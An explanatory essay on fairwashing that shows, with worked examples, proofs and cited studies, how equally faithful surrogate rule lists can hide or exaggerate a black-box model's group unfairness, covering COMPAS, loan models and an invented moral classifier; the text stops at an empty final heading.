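# Fairwashing by choice of surrogate: how equally faithful explanations can hide an unfair or unprincipled model

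## Surrogate rules and how an audit uses them

Lenders, courts and police departments use machine-learning models to predict who will default on a loan or commit another crime. Many of these are *black-box models*, meaning that outsiders can see the decisions but not how the model reaches them, either because the owner keeps the workings secret or because nobody could understand them. A common remedy is to fit a second, far simpler model, called a *surrogate*, to the first model's decisions and read it as an explanation. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) gave the word "fairwashing" its present sense of passing off an unfair model as a fair one. In the case they studied, this is done by showing people a surrogate that looks fairer than the model is.

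COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, illustrates why people want such explanations. Journalists at ProPublica suspected the score of racial bias. But Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* that nobody outside the company could establish how large the bias was or where it came from.

### From verdicts to rules

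Rule extraction of this kind goes back to the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried a neural network and built a decision tree (a branching chart of questions) from its outputs. Other researchers had been extracting rules from networks since 1988, but their methods relied on assumptions about the network's internal units. Craven and Shavlik's method needs only the outputs, so it works on any model that can be queried.

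Suppose someone wants to explain a bank's loan model. They first collect cases, say a few thousand past applications. This is the *audit set*, which the fairwashing papers call the "suing group" because it is meant to represent people who have complained. They then run the model on each case and use its decisions as labels. They don't use data on whether the applicants repaid, because the surrogate has to imitate the model, mistakes included. A learning algorithm searches for a short set of rules that reproduces the labels, and whoever runs it reports how often the rules and the model agree. Finally, somebody infers that these rules are the model's reasons, which is the step in dispute.

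The rules often take the form of a *rule list*, a fixed sequence of if-then rules with a default verdict at the end. Angelino and colleagues give a real example, which their algorithm CORELS found in ProPublica's data on offenders in Broward County, Florida. "Yes" is a prediction that the person will reoffend within two years, and "priors" are earlier offences.

```
if       age is 18–20 and sex is male     then predict yes
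else if  age is 21–23 and priors are 2–3  then predict yes
else if  priors are more than 3           then predict yes
else                                      predict no
```

The first rule whose condition holds decides the case. A 22-year-old woman with five priors fails the first condition (wrong age, wrong sex) and the second (too many priors), meets the third, and gets a "yes". With one prior, she would meet none of the conditions and get the default "no". A 19-year-old man with five priors meets both the first condition and the third. The first decides, so the stated reason is his age and sex, although his record alone would have produced the same verdict. Swapping those two rules would change the stated reason in his case without changing any predictions.

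Angelino and colleagues fitted this list to what offenders actually did. To get a surrogate instead, one replaces the true outcomes with the black-box model's verdicts and runs the same algorithm. CORELS minimises

$$\text{error} + \lambda K$$

where $K$ is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each one. With the model's verdicts as labels, the error is simply the share of cases on which list and model disagree. At $\lambda = 0.01$, a further rule earns its place only if it removes disagreement on more than one case in a hundred. A list that someone picks in this way, for agreement and brevity alone, is an *honest surrogate*.

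### Measuring agreement and measuring unfairness

*Fidelity* is the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same verdict as the model. For a surrogate $c$, a black-box model $b$ and an audit set $X$,

$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{I}\big(c(x) = b(x)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they do not. The *group gap* is the difference between two groups in their rate of favourable verdicts. If $s$ marks the group and a verdict of 1 is the favourable one, the gap of a model $f$ is

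$$\text{gap}(f) = \big|P(f(x)=1 \mid s=1) - P(f(x)=1 \mid s=0)\big|$$

Both are easy to work out by hand for an invented audit set of ten loan applicants. The surrogate and the model disagree on only one applicant, a woman whom the surrogate approves and the model rejects.

| | Model approves | Surrogate approves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 men | 4 | 4 |
| 5 women | 2 | 3 |

Fidelity is 9/10, or 0.9. The model's gap is |4/5 − 2/5| = 0.4 and the surrogate's is |4/5 − 3/5| = 0.2, so a single disagreement halves the apparent unfairness. If the surrogate had instead rejected one of the two women the model approves, fidelity would still be 0.9, but the gap would be 0.6.

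A trivial surrogate can also have high fidelity. If a bank refuses nine applicants in ten, the surrogate "refuse everyone" has a fidelity of 0.9 and a group gap of exactly zero, however the bank chooses whom to accept. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless we also know how often the model gives its most common verdict.

On real tasks, Craven and Shavlik reported fidelities between 85.7% (recognising a type of DNA sequence) and 95.9% (predicting a Congress member's party from their votes), with trees of only nine to twelve questions on average. They measured agreement on cases that were not used to grow the tree. Aïvodji and colleagues defined fidelity on the audit set itself, the same cases to which they fitted the rules. Their measure is narrower because it covers only how well the rules account for the decisions already under complaint.

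Average fidelity over all cases can also hide differences between groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) compared the fidelity of surrogates across subgroups, using sparse decision trees and additive models (which sum a separate contribution from each feature). The gap in fidelity ranged from 0 to 13.5%, and gaps appeared even when the black-box model was trained on equal numbers of cases from each group. A surrogate that accurately shows how a model treats the majority can therefore be a poor guide to how it treats everyone else.

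The group gap defined here is known in the fairness literature as the demographic parity gap. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) also uses measures that depend on the true outcome. "Equal opportunity" compares approval rates only among applicants who would have repaid, and "predictive equality" compares them only among those who would not. "Equalized odds" requires the groups to have equal approval rates in both comparisons. These measures help show whether a model rejects good applicants from one group more often or reflects a real difference in repayment. But calculating them requires knowing who would have repaid, which a lender never learns about the people it refused. Demographic parity can be calculated from the verdicts and group labels alone.

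### Explaining the model and explaining one decision

A rule list fitted to a whole audit set is a *global explanation*, which is presented as describing the model's overall behaviour. A *local explanation* covers one decision. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) treats the two as separate problems, because a local explanation only has to give the reasons for one outcome. The usual way to build a local explanation is to fit a simple model to the black-box model's behaviour on cases close to the one in question.

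*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the widely used local method LIME, argues that an explanation should at least match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. It also cautions that a good local match does not guarantee a good match across all cases. A feature that matters a great deal overall may be irrelevant to one person, and vice versa. For example, the number of priors might dominate a recidivism model in general, while age matters most for a 19-year-old with a clean record. For a single decision, fidelity is only a yes-or-no check of whether the explanation gives the same verdict as the model, which is a far weaker test than agreement over thousands of cases.

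### Developer, auditor and complainants

An audit involves three parties. The developer, or the company that deploys the model, can run the model at will and usually knows how it works. The auditor, who may be a regulator, a specialist firm, a newspaper or the users themselves, wants to find out whether the model treats people acceptably. The complainants are people who received an unfavorable decision and want to know why. A group of them might demand one explanation that covers all their cases, which calls for a global surrogate. A single applicant might instead ask about her own refusal and get a local surrogate.

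It matters a great deal who fits the surrogate. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues worried about cases where the company fits it and shows the auditor the result. They read European data-protection law as requiring explanations of automated decisions that significantly affect people, but they noted that it does not define precisely what makes an explanation valid, which they saw as a loophole for dishonest companies. Someone who receives a misleading explanation loses the grounds on which she could have contested the decision.

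The auditor can also fit the surrogate. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) did this for four risk scores, including COMPAS. They couldn't query the models and had only data on people's features, scores and later outcomes. According to their statistical test, ProPublica's COMPAS data probably lacked at least one important feature that COMPAS uses. Such an auditor is independent of the company but has less information than the company does.

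### Moral classifiers

The same method could in principle work for models that judge right and wrong. A *moral classifier* is a model trained to label descriptions of acts, for instance as permissible or wrong. One example is Delphi, the subject of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which judges everyday actions. Its makers presented it as a descriptive model of people's moral views. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replied that a system that makes ethical judgements creates and reinforces norms whatever its makers intend. If that is right, people who receive such judgements have as good a claim to see the grounds for them as a refused borrower has.

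Verdicts alone do not supply those grounds. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) draw a comparison with arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their common errors, and nobody would credit it with understanding mathematics. They cite earlier work in which researchers flipped language models' ethical verdicts by rewording a scenario while keeping its moral content. In their second experiment, they buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, and several of the six language models they tested (all from 2024 or early 2025) were worse than ordinary people at picking those facts out. The models are old by now, but the methodological point that a right verdict can rest on the wrong features still holds.

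Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, likewise doubt that existing evaluations test moral reasoning adequately. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities have since argued in *Nature* that public trust in such systems depends on "showing how and why a model responds to a moral scenario", according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works. A short list of rules seems to provide this. An auditor might reasonably feel reassured if the rules extracted from a moral classifier were based on harm, consent and broken promises, and alarmed if they were based on the characters' nationality.

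Extracting rules from a text classifier is harder because text doesn't come divided into features the way a loan application does, so someone has to decide which features the rules may mention. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models fine-tuned to classify text. It translates the classifier's internal activations into words from the model's vocabulary, keeps the words whose presence best separates the classifier's two possible outputs, and fits a rule that uses those words as variables. Averaged over six two-way tasks, such as detecting spam, toxicity and sarcasm, a rule with one variable reproduced 76.7% of the classifier's decisions on fresh cases, and a rule with sixteen reproduced 88.8%. Rules built from words that occur in the text did much worse. On the five tasks that allowed the comparison, rules with 32 such words reproduced 74.6% of decisions, against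 91.6% for rules with sixteen internal variables.

None of these tasks is moral judgement. An auditor who can see only verdicts could not use the method without inventing the features and marking every described act for them by hand. The auditor would then have a lot of freedom to choose features that make the classifier look principled.

### If the surrogate is faithful, will the faults show?

Practitioners who audit a model through a surrogate assume, usually without saying so, that a faithful surrogate will reveal the model's faults. If a model penalizes women, the extracted rules should mention sex, or at least treat women worse.

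Some evidence supports the assumption. Tan and colleagues tested their surrogates on two models they already knew something about. The first was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by the New York police is carrying a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. They fitted a surrogate to the formula's scores for 126,457 stops, and it recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, with zero for everything else. The second was a Chicago Police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The department said it used eight of the sixteen features in the data. The surrogate gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex.

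These are favourable cases. The New York formula is a plain sum, and so is the type of surrogate that Tan and colleagues fitted, so an exact match was possible. In Chicago, they could check their results only against what the department said about the model. In both tests, they wanted to describe the model accurately.

Even an honest surrogate may follow a model least closely where the model goes wrong. Gao and colleagues looked separately at 281 test cases that the classifier got wrong, and their rules matched its answers on only 66.2% of them. Rules refitted to the correct labels, using the same variables, still matched 63.7%, so fitting the rules to the classifier improved the match on its errors by 2.5 percentage points. A mislabelled message is a different fault from a gap between groups, but an auditor is looking for faults, and a surrogate with overall fidelity near 90% can still miss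 a third of them.

Many rule lists can come close to the best achievable fidelity, and statisticians call these lists the *Rashomon set*. The developer may choose which of them the auditor sees, which gives a dishonest developer a further advantage.

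## Why several rule sets can be equally faithful to one model

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) named the "Rashomon Effect" after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a death report the same facts but tell very different stories about what happened. The effect is that many different models of the same type often have about the same error. His example is a linear regression on the best five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations may fit within 1% of the best one. He wrote out three possible equations of this kind, and only one variable occurs in more than one of them, so which variables seem to matter depends on which equation is used.

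Decision trees behave the same way. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error on test cases. He was writing about models of nature, but surrogates are also fitted to data.

### The Rashomon set of surrogates

In their 2021 paper, Aïvodji and colleagues apply the idea to surrogates. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a class of surrogates, for example all rule lists with at most three rules, and let $L(c)$ be the loss of surrogate $c$ on the audit set. If $c^*$ is the surrogate with the lowest loss, the Rashomon set is

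$$\mathcal{R}_\tau = \{\, c \in \mathcal{C} : L(c) \le (1+\tau)\,L(c^*) \,\}$$

where $\tau$ is a tolerance that the analyst picks. For rule lists the natural loss is 1 − fidelity. If the best list disagrees with the model on 5% of cases and $\tau = 0.2$, the set contains every list that disagrees on at most 6%.

Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, add the tolerance instead of multiplying by it. Their condition is $L(c) \le L(c^*) + \varepsilon$, which they credit to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici. If some surrogate in the class is perfect, the lowest loss is zero, so the multiplicative version admits only perfect surrogates, while the additive version admits any surrogate with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$.

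### An invented example: broken promises

In an invented example, a moral classifier judges 1,000 descriptions of someone breaking a promise. The person who received the promise is an insider (a member of the promiser's own community) in 800 of them and an outsider in the other 200. The classifier permits the breach whenever it averts serious harm, as it does in 40% of the cases in each group. It also permits the breach in 60 of the 120 outsider cases where no harm was at stake.

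| | Cases | Model permits |
|---|---|---|
| Insider, breach averts harm | 320 | 320 |
| Insider, no harm averted | 480 | 0 |
| Outsider, breach averts harm | 80 | 80 |
| Outsider, no harm averted | 120 | 60 |

The model therefore permits 320/800 = 0.40 of the breaches against insiders and 140/200 = 0.70 of those against outsiders, a group gap of 0.30. By these verdicts, a promise to an outsider binds less than one to an insider, which few people would defend as a moral principle.

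Now suppose an auditor asks for a short rule list that explains these verdicts. Here are three candidates.

| List | A breach is permissible if … | Fidelity | Rate, insiders | Rate, outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | it averts serious harm | 94% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | it averts serious harm, or the promisee is an outsider | 94% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| C | it averts serious harm, or the promise was informal | 100% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

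List A disagrees with the model on the 60 outsider cases in which the model permits a breach that averts no harm. List B disagrees on the other 60, where it permits the breach and the model does not. List C matches the model everywhere, assuming the 60 cases are exactly the ones in the audit set where the promise was informal (such as a casual "I'll be there on Sunday") and no harm was averted.

Whether all three lists belong to the Rashomon set depends on how the set is defined. With an additive tolerance of six percentage points, they all do. With the multiplicative definition, C has zero loss, which excludes A and B at any $\tau$. But if the rules may not mention informality, C is not in the class. No list that uses only harm and group membership can have fewer than 60 disagreements, so A and B tie for the best fidelity, and both are in the set even at $\tau = 0$. Whoever chooses which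 features the rules may mention therefore has a large influence on which explanations count as faithful.

### Choosing where to disagree

Lists A and B show the first source of choice. A surrogate with 94% fidelity disagrees with the model on 6% of the cases, and its fidelity is the same whichever 6% those are. An auditor who receives A would wrongly conclude that the model treats the two groups alike. An auditor who receives B would err by the same amount in the opposite direction, concluding that the model permits every breach of a promise to an outsider.

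Two surrogates can disagree only on cases where at least one of them disagrees with the model. Two lists with 94% fidelity can therefore disagree on at most 12% of cases. A and B reach this maximum, disagreeing on 120 of the 1,000 cases.

A single case can also decide which list is more faithful. If the audit set gains one more outsider case, with no harm averted and a verdict of "permissible", list A has 61 disagreements and list B still has 60. Someone who reports the most faithful list that uses only harm and group membership would then report a gap of 0.60. Before the case was added, the two lists were tied, and the same person could equally have reported zero. Breiman found the same instability in his trees.

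Real data contain this kind of choice too. Mata, Kanamori and Arimura extended CORELS so that it lists every good rule list rather than only the best one, and they ran it on the COMPAS data with 64 possible conditions and lists of at most two conditions plus a default. It found 5,679 lists within nine percentage points of the best list's error. One pair looks like this:

```
if       juvenile felonies and charged with a felony          then predict yes
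else if  no juvenile misdemeanours and priors are more than 3 then predict yes
else                                                          predict no

if       male and any juvenile crimes                         then predict yes
else if  age is 18–20 and no priors                           then predict yes
else                                                          predict no
```

The first list is right about 62.5% of people and the second about 60.9%, yet they give different predictions for 32.5% of them. Even among lists with an error at most one percentage point above the best, one list changed the prediction for 11% of people, and 29% of people got a different prediction from at least one list.

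These lists predict reoffending, though, and their error rates are near 40%, only slightly better than the 45% or so from always answering "no". Two lists with so many errors can disagree on many cases and still be equally accurate, whereas two surrogates that each match a model on 94% of cases can disagree with each other on at most 12%.

There is also a more general reason to expect less variety among surrogates. According to Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, noise in the outcomes produces the Rashomon effect, which may be weaker where the same input always has the same label. People with the same recorded features can differ in whether they reoffend, but a model usually gives the same answer when the same application is submitted twice.

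I doubt this helps the auditor much, though, because predicting the verdicts requires all of the model's input, and a short rule list uses only a small part of it. A list limited to harm and group membership can't distinguish between the 120 outsider cases without averted harm. The model permits half of them, so the list can't predict those verdicts better than chance. Even more information is lost with a moral classifier that reads whole paragraphs, because someone has to reduce each paragraph to a few features before writing any rules.

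Rudin is more optimistic about the same multiplicity because, when many models perform equally well, some of them are probably simple, so an organisation may not need a black box.

Finding the other members of the set used to be the hard part, but it is now much easier. Mata and colleagues went through all their candidate lists in about 18 minutes, while an earlier method had found 40 lists when they stopped it after 100 minutes. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, give an approximate method for decision trees that usually recovers almost the whole set. They also prove that a modified version recovers every member that is a simple rule list. Once the set has been computed, they write, optimising for any further goal takes "only a simple loop through the set". They have in mind users who want the fairest of several good models, but a developer could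 use the same loop to pick the most flattering of several faithful surrogates.

### How large a gap can a given fidelity hide?

Fidelity does put a limit on how misleading a surrogate can be, and the limit is easy to derive. Write $\delta$ for the share of cases on which surrogate and model disagree, so that $\delta = 1 - \text{fidelity}$, and $p$ for the smaller group's share of the audit set. Split the disagreements into those in the smaller group, $\delta_1$, and those in the larger group, $\delta_0$, both as shares of all cases. The first can move the smaller group's rate of favourable verdicts by at most $\delta_1/p$, and the second can move the larger group's rate by at most $\delta_0/(1-p)$. For a model $b$ and a surrogate $c$ this gives

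$$\big|\text{gap}(b) - \text{gap}(c)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\delta_1}{p} + \frac{\delta_0}{1-p} \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{p} = \frac{1-\text{fidelity}}{p}$$

The last step holds because $p$ is the smaller of the two shares, so a disagreement has the largest effect when it is in the smaller group.

For the promise-breaking model, the limit is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. List A understates the model's gap by 0.30, hiding it completely, and list B overstates it by 0.30. The formula also fits the earlier example of ten loan applicants. The surrogate disagreed with the model on one applicant in ten, and each group contained half of the applicants, so the limit is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, the same amount by which the surrogate understated the gap.

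The limit loosens quickly as the smaller group shrinks:

| Smaller group's share | Fidelity 90% | Fidelity 94% | Fidelity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 5% | no limit | no limit | 0.20 |

"No limit" means that the formula gives a number above 1, which no gap can exceed. If a minority makes up a twentieth of the cases, a fidelity of 94% does not constrain how the surrogate portrays that minority's treatment. The limits are looser for measures such as equal opportunity, which use only part of each group. If the smaller group's applicants who would have repaid make up 10% of the audit set, the 10% row gives the limit, even though the group as a whole is larger.

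*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a similar result about predictors and true outcomes. If a predictor has a group gap of zero, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates. The theorem also applies to surrogates if the model's verdicts replace the true outcomes. A surrogate with no gap must then have disagreement rates that add up to at least the model's gap. List A's disagreement rates are zero among insiders and 60/200 = 0.30 among outsiders, which add up to exactly the model's gap.

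These figures are all maximums, reached only if every disagreement falls in the smaller group and moves its rate in the same direction. If A's 60 disagreements had been spread in proportion to group size, 48 among insiders and 12 among outsiders, and had all moved the rates in the same direction, both rates would have changed by 0.06 and the gap between them would have stayed the same.

A short rule decides whole blocks of cases together, and most blocks contain people from both groups, so it usually can't target the smaller group as precisely as someone changing verdicts one by one could. Suppose the promise-breaking model also permits 40 of the 480 insider breaches that avert no harm. Its gap is now 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. List A still shows a gap of zero, but it now disagrees with the model on 100 cases, so its fidelity falls to 90% and the ceiling rises to 0.50. It therefore hides half of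 what the formula would allow. I built the original example so that a single short rule removes exactly the offending verdicts, which is rarely possible with real models. How much of the range short rules can cover has to be measured. In experiments by Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, the range they covered was wider on income data than on recidivism data.

### Proxy features

Raising fidelity to 100% would remove any difference between the surrogate's gap and the model's. List C does reproduce the model's gap, with rates of 0.40 and 0.70, but readers have to calculate those rates to see it.

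But the auditor also wants to know why the gap exists, and C gives a reason that would mean nothing is wrong with the model. People generally take informal promises less seriously than formal ones, so if outsiders happen to receive more informal promises, an even-handed judge would excuse more of the breaches against them.

Suppose, however, that the model would reverse its verdict in each of those 60 cases if the promisee were an insider. For example, it might excuse the breach of an informal promise only when the promise was made to an outsider. The promisee's being an outsider would then matter in all 60 cases, but C never mentions outsiders. Informality is a *proxy feature* here, an acceptable-looking feature that is correlated with one the model should not use and can stand in for it.

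C can do this because the audit set contains no case where someone broke an informal promise to an insider and the breach averted no harm. C and the model would disagree only on such cases, where only C permits the breach. Checking C on new cases helps only if some of them are of this kind, and there may be none if they come from the same source as the audit set.

A perfect surrogate that avoids a given feature exists if cases that match on all the features it may use always get the same verdict from the model. Some set of rules then reproduces every verdict, although it may be very long. If two matching cases get different verdicts, any such surrogate will get at least one of them wrong. For example, if the surrogate may use only harm, 600 cases share the description "no harm averted", and the model permits 60 of them, so 60 disagreements are unavoidable. A surrogate that may also use informality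 can separate exactly those 60 cases from the rest.

Adding features can only make such clashes rarer. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million descriptions, so 1,000 cases may well have no clash. Then only the requirement that the rules be short keeps a dishonest developer from building a surrogate that looks innocent and matches the model perfectly. Theorists have since proved results about when such misleading explanations exist.

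The same thing can happen when explaining a single decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. He tells her that she would have got it with a higher income and two more years of work. This is true, and when she reapplies two years later, after a raise, she gets the loan. She would also have got it at once if she had been a man. Bob doesn't tell her this, although he had said that he prefers explanations that change as few features as possible. Alice can check the explanation he gave her and find it correct, just as C matches every verdict in the audit set.

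### Agreement in output and agreement in mechanism

C and the model agree in output, because they give the same verdicts on the cases at hand, but not in mechanism, because their verdicts don't depend on the same features in the same way. If each outsider in the 60 disputed cases becomes an insider, the model's verdict changes in all 60 cases and C's changes in none. If each promise becomes informal in the 480 insider cases where no harm was averted, C permits all 480 breaches, while a model that excuses informal promises only to outsiders still permits none. A list with perfect fidelity on the original cases is therefore wrong about nearly half of them after one feature changes.

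*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examines how often models agree in output but differ in mechanism. It measured both for eleven language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several open models from the Llama and Qwen families, to test whether a model whose internals researchers can inspect can stand in for one whose internals they can't. Its surrogates are full-size language models rather than rule lists, but the measurements are relevant to rule lists too.

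In their main test, the models answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. To measure agreement in output, the researchers compared how strongly two models leaned towards "yes". To measure agreement about causes, they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and compared how far each deletion moved the two models' answers. Both scores are squared correlations, where 1 is perfect. The median over all pairs of models was 0.72 for output and 0.45 for causes. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the score for causes fell to 0.17.

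Part of that difference comes from pooling the questions. Two competent models will both lean towards "yes" when the right answer is yes and towards "no" when it is no, which raises the output score even if they have little else in common. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose right answer was "yes", the scores were 0.50 and 0.43. For "no" they were 0.41 and 0.43. These results don't support the conclusion that models generally agree on answers and disagree on reasons. For an auditor, they mean that a high output score can come from both models getting easy cases right. In the promise-breaking example, 880 of the 1,000 verdicts follow from harm alone, and any sensible list will match them.

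Models also agreed more about causes when the cause was clear. On the third of questions where a single passage sentence strongly supported its own answer, Qwen 2.5-14B, one of the open models, identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. A moral classifier's questionable verdicts are unlikely to have such a clear cause.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, compared a surrogate's fidelity with how well it does the model's job. He trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's output. On the true costs, the network accounted for 87% of the variation and the surrogate for only 67%. An ordinary linear regression reached 78%, beating the surrogate because it was fitted to the true costs rather than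 to the network's predictions. The 8% of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed included much of what made the network accurate. Eshbaugh did not examine mechanisms or group gaps, but his result shows that a small unexplained remainder can contain the behaviour that matters, as the 60 disputed verdicts do in the case of list A.

*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) names different ways in which equally good models can diverge. Predictive multiplicity means that the models give conflicting predictions, and fairness multiplicity means that they score differently on some measure of fairness. A and B show both. Explanation multiplicity means that several explanations of the same case are equally plausible, and C is an example. The model's full rule is that a breach is permissible if it averts serious harm, or if the promisee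 is an outsider and the promise was informal. A list stating this rule gives the same verdicts as C on the audit set, so no measure computed from those verdicts can distinguish the two.

Simplicity is the obvious tie-breaker, but it favours the wrong list because the full rule needs one more condition than C. CORELS penalises each rule rather than each condition, so it would score the two lists equally, but any method that penalises conditions would rank C higher. Someone who asked only for the shortest list with the highest fidelity could therefore give the auditor an explanation that leaves out the outsiders, without meaning to mislead anybody.

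## When choosing a surrogate counts as fairwashing

In their 2019 paper, Aïvodji and colleagues define fairwashing as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". This covers more than surrogates, since a company could promote such a perception with a press release. The value also doesn't have to be equal treatment of groups. Someone would be fairwashing in this sense if they persuaded an auditor that the promise-breaking classifier holds everyone to their promises, when it excuses more breaches if the promise was made to an outsider.

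The formal definition is narrower and concerns what they call *rationalization*. Take a black-box model $b$, an audit set $X$, a group label $s$ and some fairness score $\epsilon$, where a higher score means fairer. To rationalize the model is to find a readable surrogate $c$, derived from $b$ and $X$, such that

$$\epsilon(c, X, s) > \epsilon(b, X, s)$$

If the group gap is the measure of unfairness, this means the surrogate has a smaller gap than the model. For a single decision, a parallel definition compares the two scores on similar cases.

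By this definition, list A from the promise-breaking example rationalizes the classifier, because its gap is zero and the classifier's is 0.30. List B doesn't, because its gap is 0.60. List C doesn't either, because it reproduces the classifier's gap exactly, even though it leaves the outsiders out of the explanation. The definition doesn't require fidelity, so the surrogate "approve everyone" rationalizes any model with a gap. It also doesn't depend on who chose the surrogate or why.

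Aïvodji and colleagues consider that rationalization leads to fairwashing when the surrogate's fidelity is high and its unfairness is "significantly lower" than the model's, but they give no threshold for either. Their 2021 paper defines a "global fairwashing attack" as finding a surrogate that is fairer than the model, with no minimum fidelity. In one of their experiments, they looked for surrogates at least 50% less unfair than the model, but under the definition itself, even a surrogate that is slightly fairer by accident counts as an attack.

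### Honest surrogates also understate the gap

In 2022, Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, turned the comparison into a number:

$$\text{shortfall} = \text{gap}(b) - \text{gap}(c)$$

They call this the "fairwashing violation", but "shortfall" is a better name until we know whether anyone has violated anything. They keep the sign of each gap, so a surrogate that reversed the direction of the model's bias would have a large shortfall. The shortfall is 0.30 for list A, −0.30 for list B and zero for list C.

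A positive shortfall doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong. To see why, treat the model's verdicts as the right answers and look at the surrogate's errors. Let $T$ be the surrogate's true-positive rate, the share of the model's approvals that it also approves, and let $F$ be its false-positive rate, the share of the model's refusals that it approves. Suppose that both rates are the same in each group. If the model approves a share $r$ of some group, the surrogate approves

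$$T r + F(1-r) = F + (T-F)\,r$$

of it. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's removes the lone $F$ and leaves

$$\text{gap}(c) = (T-F)\,\text{gap}(b)$$

$T - F$ is below 1 unless the surrogate is perfect, so the surrogate has a smaller gap than the model. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and a surrogate has $T = 0.95$ and $F = 0.03$ in both groups.

| | Model approves | Surrogate drops | Surrogate adds | Surrogate approves |
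|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 600 | 30 | 12 | 582 |
| 1,000 women | 400 | 20 | 18 | 398 |

The model's gap is 0.20 and the surrogate's is 0.184. Because the model approves men at a higher rate, surrogate errors that ignore sex still switch a larger share of men from approved to refused, and a larger share of women from refused to approved. This narrows the gap, and it can happen without anyone intending it. A cruder surrogate, with $T = 0.80$ and $F = 0.10$, would have a gap of only 0.14.

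The surrogate in the table agrees with the model on 96% of cases. With groups of equal size, the limit derived earlier then allows its gap to fall short of the model's 0.20 by up to 0.08, so someone who could choose where to place every disagreement could show a gap as low as 0.12. The honest surrogate falls short by 0.016, a fifth of that limit. A suspicious surrogate's gap is therefore better compared with the 0.184 that an honest surrogate of the same fidelity would show than with the model's own 0.20.

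In extreme cases, a surrogate chosen honestly shows none of the model's gap. If no short rule picks out the few applicants a strict bank accepts, a search for a short, faithful rule list may return the "refuse everyone" surrogate described earlier, for which $T$ and $F$ are both zero.

### What the theorem covers

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues state their theorem in stronger terms. If a model has a group gap, they write, "completely eliminating fairwashing is impossible", because the shortfall is always positive. Their own algebra shows that this holds only under certain conditions. Let group 0 be the group that the model favours and $r_0$ the share of it that the model approves. When the error rates can differ between groups, the shortfall is

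$$\text{gap}(b)\,(1 - T_1 + F_1) \;-\; (T_0 - T_1)\,r_0 \;-\; (F_0 - F_1)(1 - r_0)$$

When error rates are equal, the last two terms vanish. The first term is called irreducible because it depends on the model's gap and on errors within a single group, and it is positive unless the surrogate is perfect. When error rates differ, however, the other two terms can cancel it.

In the promise-breaking example, a surrogate could wrongly forbid 48 of the 320 insider breaches and 12 of the 140 outsider breaches that the classifier permits. Its fidelity would be 94%. Its approval rates would be 272/800 = 0.34 for insiders and 128/200 = 0.64 for outsiders, so its gap would be 0.30, the same as the classifier's. The true-positive rates (0.85 for insiders, about 0.91 for outsiders) differ by just enough to bring the shortfall to zero. List C's shortfall is also zero, because it matches the classifier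 perfectly, and list B's is negative.

The theorem excludes cases like list B by assuming that the shortfall is non-negative. The stated reason is that a model's owner has no incentive to present a surrogate that makes the model look worse. This is a reasonable prediction of what a company would submit to an auditor, but such surrogates can still exist, and an auditor who fits her own could easily end up with list B.

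Equal error rates are also a simplifying assumption, because surrogates can match a model better in one group than in another, as *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* found. An honest surrogate can therefore understate a gap by more or less than the simple formula predicts, or overstate it.

The theorem shows that a surrogate whose errors don't depend on group membership still understates the model's gap, and that the shortfall grows in absolute terms as the model becomes more unfair. Few models have a gap of exactly zero, and Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues note that even regulators tolerate small gaps. Some shortfall is therefore normal, and the researchers accept that a difference between the model's gap and the surrogate's cannot by itself reveal fairwashing. The detector they build on the theorem instead compares the surrogate's error rates across groups.

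### Effect, intent and procedure

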